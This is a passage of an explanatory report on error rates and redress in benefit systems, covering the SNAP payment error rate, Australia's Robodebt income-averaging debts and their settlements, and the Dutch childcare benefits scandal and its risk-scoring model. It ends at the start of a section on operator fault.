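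The SNAP payment error rate measures the dollar value of errors rather than the number of wrong decisions. Reviewers check a random sample of households that receive SNAP, add up overpayments and underpayments of more than $58 (the 2026 threshold), and divide by the total benefits paid. The US Department of Agriculture put the national rate for fiscal 2025 at 10.62%, or $10.1 billion (USDA, 2026), down from 10.93% the year before (USDA, 2025). The department said in its 2025 publication that the rate does not measure fraud.

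The samples are small given how much money depends on them. In 2023, federal reviewers checked between 155 and 428 cases per state. Bauer and Schanzenbach calculate that the average standard error is about 1.1 points, so a typical 95% interval is 4.4 points wide, more than twice the width of the middle tiers. They estimate that California, based on its 2023 figures, had about an even chance of paying nothing or paying 15%, which would have been over $2 billion.

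Sampling errors don't always cancel out over time. With a standard error of 1.1 points, a state whose true rate is 5% has about an 18% chance of being measured at 6% or more. It would then owe at least 5% of its benefit costs, but it would get no refund in years when the sample understated its rate. SNAP's older penalties, which remain in force, avoid most of this problem because they apply only if the lower end of a state's confidence interval is above 105% of the national rate for two years running. Congress could have used the lower end for the new tiers too.

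Supporters of the law focus more on the incentive than the statistics. AEI's *Why Congress Shouldn’t Change SNAP’s New Payment Error Approach* argues that states can correct many of the mistakes and finally have a financial reason to do so. A Senate committee has approved a bill to delay the charges by a year and later raise the top share to 20%. In December, *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors* (Boccia and Turman, 2026) urged Congress to reject the delay.

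The error rate captures only some of the harm to recipients. Of the 10.62%, overpayments made up 9.28 points and underpayments 1.33, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families*. So underpaid households lost roughly $1.3 billion. But the sample includes only households that receive SNAP, so it misses the losses of eligible families whom a state wrongly refuses. The rate can also overstate waste, because a procedural mistake can make an eligible family's entire benefit count as an error.

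A state can therefore lower its error rate by excluding the people whose cases are hardest to get right. Suppose it pays $1 billion in benefits with $80 million in errors. Its rate is 8%, so it owes $100 million. Households with irregular earnings receive $100 million of the benefits and account for $30 million of the errors. If the state makes applying so difficult that they all drop out, its rate falls to 5.6% and it owes nothing.

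SNAP caseloads fell 9.9% between June 2025 and April 2026. *State Incentives and Caseload Responses to SNAP Cost Sharing* (Corinth, 2026) discusses the concern that this incentive explains much of the drop. Some of the drop was intended, because the 2025 law also tightened eligibility. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Must Delay SNAP Cost Shift to Stanch SNAP Participation Losses* argues that the losses are too large to be explained by tighter eligibility alone, and that they include many children, older people and people with disabilities.

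The government checks a sample of refusals and terminations separately. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, reports that the error rate was 43.81% in fiscal 2024 and above 50% in 14 states. That rate also counts faulty notices and other procedural mistakes, so it doesn't mean that 44% of the households refused or terminated were eligible. A state's share of benefit costs doesn't depend on this rate, so a state pays nothing extra for wrongly turning families away.

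## Robodebt: unlawful debts raised by averaging income

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for welfare recipients who had been overpaid because they under-reported their earnings. It took each person's annual earnings from tax records and assumed that they had earned the same amount every fortnight. This assumption was usually wrong for the many recipients with casual or irregular work.

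### How averaging creates a debt

Suppose a casual worker has the same employer all year. She earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, when she claims Newstart Allowance, the main unemployment benefit at the time. In late 2015 a single person without children could get about A$523 a fortnight, excluding supplements. The first A$102 of income in a fortnight did not reduce the payment. Each dollar from there to A$252 reduced it by 50 cents, and each dollar above that by 60 cents. She earned nothing in the fortnights she claimed for, so she correctly received 13 full payments, or about A$6,800.

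Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, which averages out at A$1,000 a fortnight. If she had really earned that much while claiming, each payment should have been smaller by

0.5 × (252 − 102) + 0.6 × (1,000 − 252) = A$523.80

That is the whole payment, so averaging produces a debt of A$6,800 for someone who reported her income correctly and owes nothing. The average also understates her income in the 13 fortnights when she worked, but she received no benefit then, so nothing offsets the debt. Her tax record would look the same if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, hidden it and owed the money, so the annual total can't be used to tell whether the debt is real.

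Averaging can also err in the recipient's favor. Someone on Newstart all year who earned A$500 every second fortnight should have lost about A$224 of benefit in each fortnight with earnings. Averaged to A$250 a fortnight, the same income would have reduced their benefit by only A$74 a fortnight, or A$148 over two. But the department's manual told staff to continue only if the calculation showed a debt of more than A$50, so these errors did not lead to refunds that might have offset the false debts.

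Justice Jonathan Beach (2026) states in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of about A$4,070 each. It collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, or nearly nine in ten, who paid about A$1,970 on average.

The government later admitted that averaging alone was not a proper basis for any of these debts, so their legal error rate was 100%. The share of recipients who owed nothing was lower, because some had been overpaid.

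### How recipients had to disprove the debt

Normally, whoever claims a debt has to prove it. The Commonwealth of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), filed in former student Deanna Amato's test case, shows how Robodebt reversed this. The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, multiplied a person's annual earnings by the share of the year they had spent on benefits and compared the result with the income they had reported. For the casual worker, this means comparing A$13,000 with a reported income of zero. The department then sent a letter asking about the difference.

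If the person didn't respond within 28 days, a compliance officer calculated the averages, looked for an explanation in the person's file and tried twice to phone. If nobody answered, or the person couldn't explain the difference, under the manual the officer had to treat the averages as accurate enough to establish a debt, even though an average doesn't show what someone earned in any particular fortnight. The government had records of the income the person had reported each fortnight, but the officer could not rely on them unless the person verified them in a conversation.

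Recipients could overturn a debt by producing payslips or bank statements, but these were often many years old. The scheme looked for overpayments as far back as 2010–11, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator.

Amato had worked at a café throughout 2011–12 and received a student benefit for the last few months of that year. In September 2017 the department wrote to an address she had left three years earlier. She was no longer on benefits, so she had no duty to tell the department that she had moved. The post office recorded that letter as delivered, but a second letter came back. In February 2018 an officer left her two phone messages, 26 hours apart. Less than an hour after the second message, the officer averaged her A$24,811 in wages over the year. This gave her an income of about A$950 a fortnight, even for the fortnights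 for which she had reported her actual income. With a penalty for not responding, this produced a debt of A$2,754, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019). She had received A$2,882 in benefits for the period. The department then took her tax refund to pay the debt.

An officer handled Amato's case, so the decision wasn't fully automated. But the manual set out what any officer should conclude from her silence. Others lost much larger sums. In 2017 the government took A$11,500 without warning from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026).

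### Why individual appeals didn't stop the scheme

When people contested their debts, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed benefit decisions, repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt. The department accepted the result in each case but kept averaging other people's income. It could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier, but that would have made the cases public. The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme, quoted in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, said the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". The commission recommended a system for bringing important tribunal rulings to departments' attention.

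Losing 1,000 appeals over average-sized debts would have cost the government about A$4 million, compared with the A$1.763 billion it was claiming. Correcting errors one at a time helped the people who appealed but put very little pressure on the department to change the rule.

A court ruling might have put more pressure on the government, because it would have been public and hard to ignore. But when a recipient named Madeleine Masterton sued, the government canceled her debt, according to Independent Australia's *The rise and fall of Robodebt*. The government conceded the next case, Amato's, shortly before the hearing, as The Canberra Times reported in *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*. On November 27, 2019, the Federal Court made orders, agreed by both sides, that Amato's debt was invalid, and awarded her A$92 in interest.

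A week earlier, the government had announced that it would no longer raise debts based only on averaging, according to Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful* (2019). The timing suggests that the test case prompted this change, after hundreds of thousands of letters and many tribunal decisions had not. The government was also facing a class action, filed by six other recipients on November 19, which it couldn't end by canceling a few debts.

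### The first settlement

The class action claimed *unjust enrichment* and negligence. Unjust enrichment requires someone who has received money without a legal basis to give it back, however careful they were. This claim was strong once the government admitted that it had no proper basis for the debts, but it covered only the money taken and the benefit of having held it. The negligence claim sought compensation for financial loss and distress. The judge called it "something of a distraction", according to Level 27 Chambers' *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2) [2021] FCA 634*.

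The two sides settled without a trial. The government refunded or canceled the debts and agreed to pay A$112 million in interest and legal costs, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. That works out to less than A$300 for each of the 381,000 people who had paid something. It mainly compensated them for the use of their money rather than for the hardship the scheme caused.

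In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Justice Bernard Murphy (2021) approved the settlement and declared that a debt was invalid if the government had relied only on averaged tax data, without evidence that the person was likely to have earned a steady income. He called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration" and thought it should have been obvious to ministers and senior officials that averaging was unreliable. The recipients had also asked for extra damages on the basis that the government knew it was acting unlawfully. Murphy recalled the saying that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy, and he saw little evidence that the government knew.

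### What the Royal Commission uncovered

The Royal Commission into Robodebt, a public inquiry with the power to demand documents and question witnesses, began in August 2022 under the former judge Catherine Holmes and reported in July 2023. The government gave it over 958,000 documents, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Many had never reached the lawyers who settled the class action.

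The documents showed that officials had known about the legal problem from the beginning. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, which based benefits on actual fortnightly income. In February 2015, the Department of Human Services told ministers in a document that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, signed it on February 20.

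By March 3, the proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was necessary. It didn't mention averaging and falsely said that the method of assessing income would not change. The government expected the package of welfare measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

Officials later described averaging as a last resort, for use only after a proper investigation, but the department's planned workload makes that hard to believe. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in robodebt rollout* reports that the department planned 867,000 reviews over three years, or 289,000 a year, but had the staff to investigate fewer than 30,000 a year by hand. At that rate, investigating every case by hand would have taken about 29 years.

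The Royal Commission concluded that by early 2017 it was apparent that the scheme was unfair, cruel and probably illegal, but the scheme continued for almost three more years.

### Misfeasance in public office

This evidence made a third claim possible. *Misfeasance in public office* is a tort that punishes officials for abusing their powers, and it is much harder to prove than negligence. As Beach sets it out, the claimant has to show four things:

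- The official did something that was beyond their legal power.
- They did it while purporting to carry out their public duties.
- They knew it was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. They also intended or knew that it was likely to cause harm, or consciously disregarded that risk.
- It caused the claimant damage.

The government had conceded that the debts were unlawful, so the dispute would have been mainly about what particular officials knew. The new claim accused five officials: the head of the Department of Human Services, one of its deputy secretaries, its general manager for business integrity, its chief lawyer, and a deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services. It is a separate question whether an organization can be at fault when no single person in it knows enough.

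The 2021 settlement had ended the claims of everyone in the class, so in September 2024 two members, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, asked for permission to appeal against it after the deadline. They argued that no judge would have approved A$112 million if the new evidence had been available. The two sides reached a new agreement in July 2025, before the appeal was heard.

Beach approved it on June 23, 2026, after setting aside the main 2021 orders with both sides' consent. The government will pay A$475 million in compensation, on top of the A$112 million, which recipients keep. It will also pay A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million to administer the payments.

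No court has decided whether any official committed misfeasance. Beach thought that the tort would have been hard to prove, but that the case was stronger for the years after 2017 than for 2015. If the recipients had proved it, he thought it would have been "smooth sailing" to make the government liable for its officials.

The new compensation is more than four times the first settlement, although the averaging rule and the debts were the same. The difference came mostly from evidence about what officials knew, and the recipients' lawyers had not seen the most important evidence when they settled in 2021. Some of the increase reflects new payments for distress and for bereaved relatives, and both sums were compromises. Without a public inquiry, the first settlement would probably have been final.

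AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure matches the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements, so it apparently includes about A$1 billion that the government claimed but never collected. The settlements total about A$660 million.

### Who gets paid, and how much

The new settlement sorts people by what happened to their debts. Those who qualify for a fixed payment can choose it or ask for an individual assessment.

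| Category | Who is in it | Fixed payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People with a debt based partly or wholly on averaging, of which the government collected nothing | A$1,000, if they show that the debt caused them a loss |
| 2 | People with a debt based wholly on averaging, of which the government collected some or all | A$1,750, without further proof |
| 3(a) | People whose debt the government later recalculated properly, and who had paid more than they owed | A$1,750, without further proof |
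| 3(b) | People whose debt the government later recalculated properly, and who had paid no more than they owed | A$1,000, if they show that the debt caused them a loss |
| 4 | People who got a letter and supplied their own income figures, which the government used to calculate the debt | Nothing |
| 5 | People close to someone in categories 1 to 3 whose death a debt contributed to, and who developed a psychiatric illness as a result | None, but they can ask for an individual assessment |

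Category 5 is new and covers, among others, relatives of people who took their own lives. Two mothers whose sons had died spoke at the approval hearing.

An individual assessment can lead to a much larger payment, but the claimant has to prove the loss. The payment can include interest, funeral costs if the recipient has died, and other financial losses that the debt foreseeably caused. Compensation is capped at A$20,000 for distress and similar harm that follows from a financial loss or physical injury, and at A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. *Aggravated damages*, which compensate for harm made worse by the defendant's conduct, have no cap. Claimants can ask for a reassessment within 60 days. If the approved claims exceed the money available, everyone with an individual assessment takes the same percentage cut, but Beach expected them to get close to the full amount.

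If all of the roughly 125,000 people mentioned in AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* took the standard payment of A$1,750, the total would be about A$219 million, less than half of the fund. Any money left over goes back to the government. Letting people choose a standard payment instead of an individual one spares most of them from having to document losses that are several years old.

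The exclusion of category 4 is harder to accept. These people received the same letters and also had to find old records, and some objected that they had done nothing wrong. Beach considered the exclusion fair because the government never raised an unlawful debt against them. That is a reasonable place to draw a legal line, but it leaves people without compensation for doing the department's work.

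A larger group missed out because they did not register. The 2021 settlement did not require registration, but under the new one only people who registered by May 15, 2026 can receive money. By March, about 116,000 people, or 34.4% of those eligible, had registered. Under Australia's opt-out procedure, the settlement binds everyone who stayed in the case, including those who did not register. Beach accepted that many recipients plausibly struggle with official paperwork, but he found the registration rate neither especially high nor troublingly low.

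Running the scheme could cost up to A$60 million, or about A$480 for each of the 125,000. The government pays this separately, so it doesn't reduce the compensation. Gordon Legal, the law firm that brought the class action, will administer the payments. An independent assessor will check its costs.

Omni Bridgeway, the company that financed the appeal, takes its share from the fund. It asked for A$71.25 million, or 15% of the fund. Beach reduced this to A$35 million because an early settlement had limited the company's risk. That amount is about six times the A$5.9 million the company had spent or owed by May. Caulfield (2026) reported in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* that the company has appealed.

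In October 2026, Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* listed the fixed payments for October 2026 to March 2027. Individual payments should start in mid-2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended. Recipients won't pay tax on the money.

### What happened to the officials and ministers

The Royal Commission criticized ministers as well as officials. It found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he knew that the plan used averaging and needed new legislation but didn't ask why the proposal no longer said so. It also found that Alan Tudge, who became Minister for Human Services in 2016, had abused his power by using recipients' information in the media to discourage criticism.

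In a sealed chapter, the Royal Commission referred Morrison and five senior officials to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. According to Curtis, in *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats*, that body first decided not to investigate, saying the Royal Commission had already fully explored their conduct. It later reversed this decision and began an investigation in April 2025.

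In March 2026 the commission found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, had misled officials at the Department of Social Services in 2015 by telling them the scheme would not involve averaging. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services, had misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, in 2017, partly by leaving the 2014 legal advice out of her department's response. The commission cleared Morrison and the other three, Kathryn Campbell, Annette Musolino and Catherine Halbert, of corrupt conduct.

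The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution. Its *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) explains that prosecutors could not use as evidence against the two what they had told the commission's investigators. Withnell, for example, had admitted that he always knew the plan involved averaging and that he wrote the changes that hid it. The commission thought a jury would have reasonable doubt without such admissions. It also thought colleagues might have persuaded Withnell that no new law was necessary, so it did not find that he meant to mislead the Cabinet committee. De Somerville called the decision not to seek charges "grossly disappointing".

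In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) said that the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) had cleared him of misleading Cabinet. He said that officials had devised the scheme and failed to tell him it needed legislation, and that he had left the post before it started. The NACC largely agreed. It held that he was expected to rely on his department's advice and rejected the claim that he should have realized the proposal was misleading.

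The two inquiries disagree on this point, and the evidence partly supports each. Only the anti-corruption commission had Withnell's admissions, which show that someone deliberately misled the officials responsible for advising Morrison. But the document Morrison signed on February 20 stated that the plan needed new legislation, and the proposal less than two weeks later stated that it didn't. A minister could notice that change and ask about it without legal training.

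Three months after the anti-corruption findings, Beach took the stricter view of ministers' duties. In closing remarks he described as personal, he said ministers must properly inform themselves about automated systems before imposing them on the public. He added that the ministers and departments behind Robodebt could take great risks because they were "insulated and detached from the consequences". The settlement does not change that, because the compensation comes from public funds, not from anyone who designed or approved the scheme.

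## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For years, the Dutch tax office wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and made them repay their childcare benefit, often tens of thousands of euros each. The scandal became public in 2018, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. The tax office used a discriminatory algorithm, but only to pick applications for staff to check, and it probably never picked most of the people the government now recognizes as victims. Even so, people often describe the scandal as a case of an algorithm ruining families.

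### Four things that people blame together

The Dutch government pays part of working parents' childcare costs, from a third for the highest incomes to 96% for the lowest, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). It pays in advance and settles the exact amount later. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), the junior finance minister then responsible for benefits, explained to parliament how the tax office had policed these payments. Four parts of the system matter here:

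- The *risk classification model* scored applications for childcare and rent benefits every month from April 2013 to November 2019, and sent those with the highest scores to staff.
- Staff asked applicants for documents and decided whether they were entitled to the money. The model made no decisions about entitlement.
- A separate team ran *group fraud investigations* into people suspected of helping others to cheat, usually childcare providers. The tax office could then check all the parents who used a provider.
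- Under the *all-or-nothing rule*, staff could cancel a parent's whole benefit because a document was missing or because the parent had not paid a small part of their own share of the costs.

The all-or-nothing rule made small mistakes so expensive. Suppose a low-income mother's childcare costs €15,000 a year and the government pays 96% of it, or €14,400. She owes the provider the other €600 but pays only €400. Under the rule, she has to repay the full €14,400 because of a €200 shortfall. If the government instead covered 96% of the €14,800 the provider received, she would have to repay €192. A high earner with the same shortfall, who gets a third of the costs, would have to repay €5,000 under the all-or-nothing rule. The rule therefore hit the poorest parents hardest, even without an algorithm.

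Parents who couldn't repay everything at once could ask for a payment plan based on what they could afford. The tax office refused these plans to people it had labeled as acting with intent or gross negligence. According to Amnesty, the office gave that label by default to alleged fraudsters who had to repay more than €3,000.

The four parts were not completely separate. In 2021 the ministry told parliament that the group investigations had not used the model. The next Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022) corrected that statement, because the tax office had also given the risk scores to a team that helped start those investigations.

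### What the model scored

Analysts and enforcement staff chose the model's indicators from experience. The model then learned from past cases which combinations of indicators best separated correct applications from incorrect ones. Some of the first cases came from a register of suspected fraud, and later ones included the results of checks on people the tax office had put on a watchlist. The model therefore learned partly from the decisions of officials who were applying the all-or-nothing rule to people they already suspected.

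Some indicators were technical, such as whether the rent in a rent benefit application was divisible by ten, since a round number might mean the applicant had not copied it from the lease. Others were personal. The table compares the people staff checked because of the model with everyone who received childcare benefit, using figures from the ministry's *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, which it sent to parliament in April 2022.

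| | Selected for a check | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch nationals | 79% | 96% |
| Average income of the applicant | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Has a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Monthly hours of work needed to justify the childcare | 147 | 57 |
| Median time since getting a Dutch citizen number | 2 years | 28 years |

On these figures, recipients without Dutch nationality were about six times as likely as Dutch recipients to be selected. The model used nationality directly, as a yes-or-no input for Dutch citizenship. It also used the age of the applicant's citizen number, which the ministry's documentation described as a way to tell how long someone had been in the country.

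The ministry pointed out that foreign nationality could never trigger a check on its own, and that most of the people selected would probably have had a high score without it. That may be true, but staff checked only the highest scores, so anything that raised a score must have caused some people to be selected who otherwise would not have been. The ministry could not tell how many, because the indicators interacted and their weights kept changing. It also noted that people with low incomes receive the largest benefits and so risk the largest repayments, which justifies checking them early but not using nationality.

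In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and it later fined the ministry. Amnesty calls it racial profiling. The government replied that asking whether someone is Dutch differs from using their nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty rightly rejects this, since the answer raised the scores of everyone who wasn't Dutch. Amnesty also criticizes the model as a black box, because staff who received an application did not know why its score was high.

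The Authority found discrimination outside the model too. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, officials investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. They used an ordinary database search, so turning off the model would not have prevented this.

### How much of the harm came from the model

*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*, a later study by the ministry, examined what happened to the people the model selected. Staff had checked almost 93,000 applications, about 26,000 for childcare benefit and the rest for rent benefit. They reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of cases.

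That apparently high success rate doesn't show that the model was accurate, because a missing signature could count as an error under the all-or-nothing rule. The figures also don't show how often staff would have found such defects in other people's applications, so the 2022 analysis recommended random samples and control groups for future models.

In January 2024 the ministry counted about 5,500 recognized victims of the scandal among the more than 80,000 people the model had selected. By the end of 2025 the government had recognized 43,753 victims, so the model had selected only about one in eight of them. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the ministry was still assessing applications for compensation when it made its count, records from the model's first year are incomplete, and some of the model's scores went to other teams. However, some of the 5,500 may have been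 selected only for a check of their rent benefit, which would not explain what happened to their childcare benefit.

The ministry also asked whether staff had treated the model's cases more harshly than others. It compared 600 childcare applications selected by the model with 600 that staff had checked simply because the benefit was large. Each group included 100 applications chosen because the applicants were recognized victims. The other 500 included 146 recognized victims in the model's group and 145 in the comparison group. These figures suggest that what happened to an application after selection did not depend much on whether the model had selected it. They don't give the rate of recognized victims among everyone checked, because the researchers had picked equal numbers of cases with each outcome.

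The one notable difference was that staff more often marked people from the model's group for a manual check of every future change, in 233 of 600 cases compared with 186. The ministry was studying its own conduct, though two outside professors supervised the work. The ministry also did not examine whether the model should have selected these people.

Without the model, staff would probably have checked about as many applications, because the number depended on how much time the office had. But a random selection would have included more parents with higher incomes, who had less to repay, and might have turned up fewer defects. So the model probably increased the total harm somewhat, as well as shifting it toward single parents, people with low incomes and people without Dutch nationality.

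It seems fair to attribute that shift and a minority of the financial harm to the model. The rest of the harm came mainly from the all-or-nothing rule and the officials who applied it. Amnesty calls the model a small but important part of the scandal. The discrimination was also wrong in itself, even for people who kept their benefit after a check, and Amnesty wants the government to compensate people for it separately. The ministry had not decided whether to do so when it published its study.

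### Why appeals didn't help

Few people contested the decisions. The almost 93,000 checks led to about 3,700 formal objections (4%) and 334 court appeals (0.4%). In the ministry's sample of 600 childcare applications selected by the model, 67 parents objected or asked for a revision, and 46 of them succeeded. But Amnesty reports that many parents couldn't find out which document was missing, so they couldn't supply it.

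Parents who really had made a small mistake were in a worse position. For years the country's highest court for benefit cases, a division of the Council of State, read the law as requiring them to repay the whole amount, and lower courts generally followed it. An appeal could therefore help only if the tax office had applied the rule incorrectly. In Australia, by contrast, the tribunal kept rejecting Robodebt's averaging, but the government ignored it.

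On October 23, 2019, the Council of State abandoned its strict reading of the law. It held that the tax office could reduce a benefit in proportion to the costs the parent had failed to pay, and had to consider the parent's circumstances before demanding money back. The tax office stopped applying the strict rule at about the same time. In a 2021 review of its own role, the court concluded that it had kept to the strict reading for too long.

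The courts would have judged many of the full repayments correct before October 2019 and wrong afterward, so the legal error rate of the old decisions depends on when they are judged. Courts are supposed to catch a faulty rule, but when the highest court accepts one, lower courts follow its precedent and repeat the error in every case where the rule applies.

### At least €30,000 for every victim

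In late 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it recognized as a victim. It expected several thousand people to qualify. Over 69,000 applied, and the government had assessed nearly all of them by the end of 2025 (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2026). The average payment after a full assessment was €40,400.

In March, Palmen gave more detail in the Vaste commissie voor Financiën's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a list of her answers to parliament's finance committee. About 60% of recognized victims received exactly €30,000, and nearly 1,900 people received more than €90,000. When the committee asked how often the payment exceeded the actual harm, she described how much people had received but did not estimate the harm.

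The government made many mistakes in deciding who qualified. Its quick first check missed 14,805 people, about a third of all recognized victims, whom officials recognized only after a full assessment.

The payments are also a small part of the total cost. The recovery operation cost about €6.9 billion through 2025, of which just over €1.7 billion went to parents through the €30,000 scheme and the full assessments. The government also pays off victims' debts, supports their children and former partners, and compensates some parents for additional damage. Running the operation is expensive too. At the start of 2025, the organization that assesses victims had the equivalent of 2,320 full-time staff. Spending through 2025 was about €158,000 per recognized victim, almost four times the average payment. The government has set aside €11.6 billion for the whole operation, or about €265,000 per victim.

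### The queue for additional damages

Some parents lost far more than €30,000, for example because they had to sell their home or could no longer work. They can claim additional damages, but for years most of these claims went to a committee that calculated each person's actual loss. By early 2026 about 9,000 parents were waiting, and the committee could handle about 900 a year.

An advisory committee led by Chris van Dam, a former member of parliament, warned in January 2025 that the recovery could take 15 to 20 years, according to NL Times' *Benefits scandal compensation could take 20 years if gov't doesn't intervene* (2025). The committee proposed two simpler routes, which the government adopted. Parents can tell their story to SGH, a foundation started by Princess Laurentien that works out the damages with them, or they can list their losses themselves on MijnHerstel, a government website.

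Both routes use the same standard sums. If a parent lost a job or a home while the tax office was wrongly demanding money, the government presumes that its demands were the cause, so parents don't have to prove a link that may be impossible to establish years later. By March 2026, about 1,700 parents had settled through SGH under its current contract, for an average of €76,000 on top of what they had already received.

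The presumption has limits. The ministry at first kept parents with fairly small repayments out of both routes, because a small debt was a less plausible cause of a divorce or a lost home. It also excluded people whose only complaint was that the tax office had wrongly labeled them as negligent, since their repayments were in principle correct.

Parents whose losses are too large for the standard sums can ask for an individual calculation, but then they have to show that the tax office's demands probably caused each loss. They can't go back to the standard offer if the result is lower, and Palmen expects it to be lower for many of them. That will discourage weak claims, but it may also discourage people with large losses and poor records.

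The courts had already tried to speed up the recovery operation by ordering the ministry to decide cases by set dates. The ministry missed 14,083 of these 17,937 deadlines (79%), and usually owed the parent a penalty payment when it did. On June 3, 2026, the Council of State ruled that these penalties could no longer be considered an effective incentive, according to a July 3 letter to parliament from the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2026). Palmen agreed that the system could not handle so many people on time and had therefore broken the law.

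The penalties probably failed because they came out of public money and paying them did not give the ministry more people to decide cases. The ruling also covered how the ministry directs parents to the different routes and when it needs independent advice. In response, Palmen promised that parents could choose an individual calculation and a formal decision from the start. The ministry will now examine each of these claims first, and an independent committee will advise mainly on the disputed points.

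By June 1, 2026, more than 20,000 parents had applied for additional damages, and the ministry expected about 26,000 to apply in total. The half-yearly progress report, 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026* (2026), said settlements through MijnHerstel were speeding up. SGH, however, completed about 300 claims a month and needed to complete at least 675 for the government to make everyone an offer by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). At 300 a month, SGH would finish about 4,600 by then, fewer than the 7,250 requests it already had in July.

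Four out of five parents still choose SGH, although it takes about three months to produce an offer and MijnHerstel takes one month, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). Some parents also have to wait before SGH even starts. Moinat (2026) put that wait at 180 days in the parliamentary question *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*, citing the newspaper Trouw. Parents who no longer trust the government may well accept a delay to avoid dealing with it directly.

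Palmen set up a task force in September to speed up redress. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reported that by October the government was expected to miss its deadline anyway, and that Palmen told parliament a year's delay would cost about €200 million.

### Whether 20,000 people were wrongly compensated

In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the roughly 44,000 people compensated were not really victims. NRC relied on internal emails and memos and on seven people closely involved, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). At €30,000 each, these payments would come to at least €600 million.

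The government recognized many parents as victims because the tax office had apparently stopped their benefit without giving them a chance to respond. NRC's sources say the office's records show it did write to many of these parents, and that ministers and senior officials kept the assessors from using the records. Government auditors confirmed earlier in 2026 that the records exist and found no reason to doubt their accuracy. The ministry said people had widely assumed at the start that the records were incomplete, so it had decided to believe parents who said they never got a letter.

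In her letter of July 3, Palmen called NRC's account incorrect and incomplete. She argued that the records show that the office sent a standard letter, but not whether or how the parent replied. A missing letter was also never enough by itself to make someone a victim. Assessors considered five signs of bias, such as demanding too many documents or cutting a benefit over the slightest irregularity, and they did not record which parents qualified because of a missing letter. Finding out would require repeating every assessment, including the interview with the parent. She refused to do that because the government had promised parents that they could keep the money.

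The ministry's earlier study of the model partly supports her. The law required the tax office to send a reminder and wait for the deadline before stopping a benefit. In the study's sample of childcare cases selected by the model, 221 parents had not fully answered the first letter, and the office had sent a reminder to only 71 of them. In some procedures it stopped the benefit on the same day it sent the reminder. So a record of a letter doesn't prove that the office treated the parent fairly.

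Palmen's reply is much weaker as a rebuttal of NRC's main claim. If nobody can tell how many people qualified because of a missing letter, she can't know that 20,000 is wrong. Officials could find out without repeating every assessment. They could fully reassess 400 recognized victims chosen at random, guaranteeing that nobody would lose money, and estimate the share of wrong payments to within about five percentage points. Those 400 people would have to go through their story again, and some would surely refuse, which could bias the result. But the burden would be far smaller than the one Palmen rejected, and the sample would show whether the government had mistakenly paid a few thousand of the recognized victims or nearly half of them.

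## Who is at fault for a system's error rate

Every large system makes mistakes, so System A's 100,000 errors don't prove that anyone was careless. Suppose a second check of every claim would cost $2 and catch half of the errors. The operator would have to spend $20 million to save claimants $10 million, and few courts would blame it for not adding the check. But if 90% of the errors came from the 10% of claims with irregular dates, checking only those claims would cost $2 million and save claimants $9 million. An operator that knew this and still didn't check them would be hard to defend.

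### Four grounds for blame

An operator can be at fault for choosing a bad rule, failing to measure its error rate, tolerating a known error rate, or failing to correct past decisions. Suppose System A's faulty rule takes effect on January 1 and causes its 100,000 errors evenly over the year. A routine check would have exposed the fault by the end of March. A manager learns of it at the end of June, but the operator keeps the rule until December 31 and never revisits the old claims.

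| Ground | What claimants would have to show | Errors it covers |
|---|---|---|
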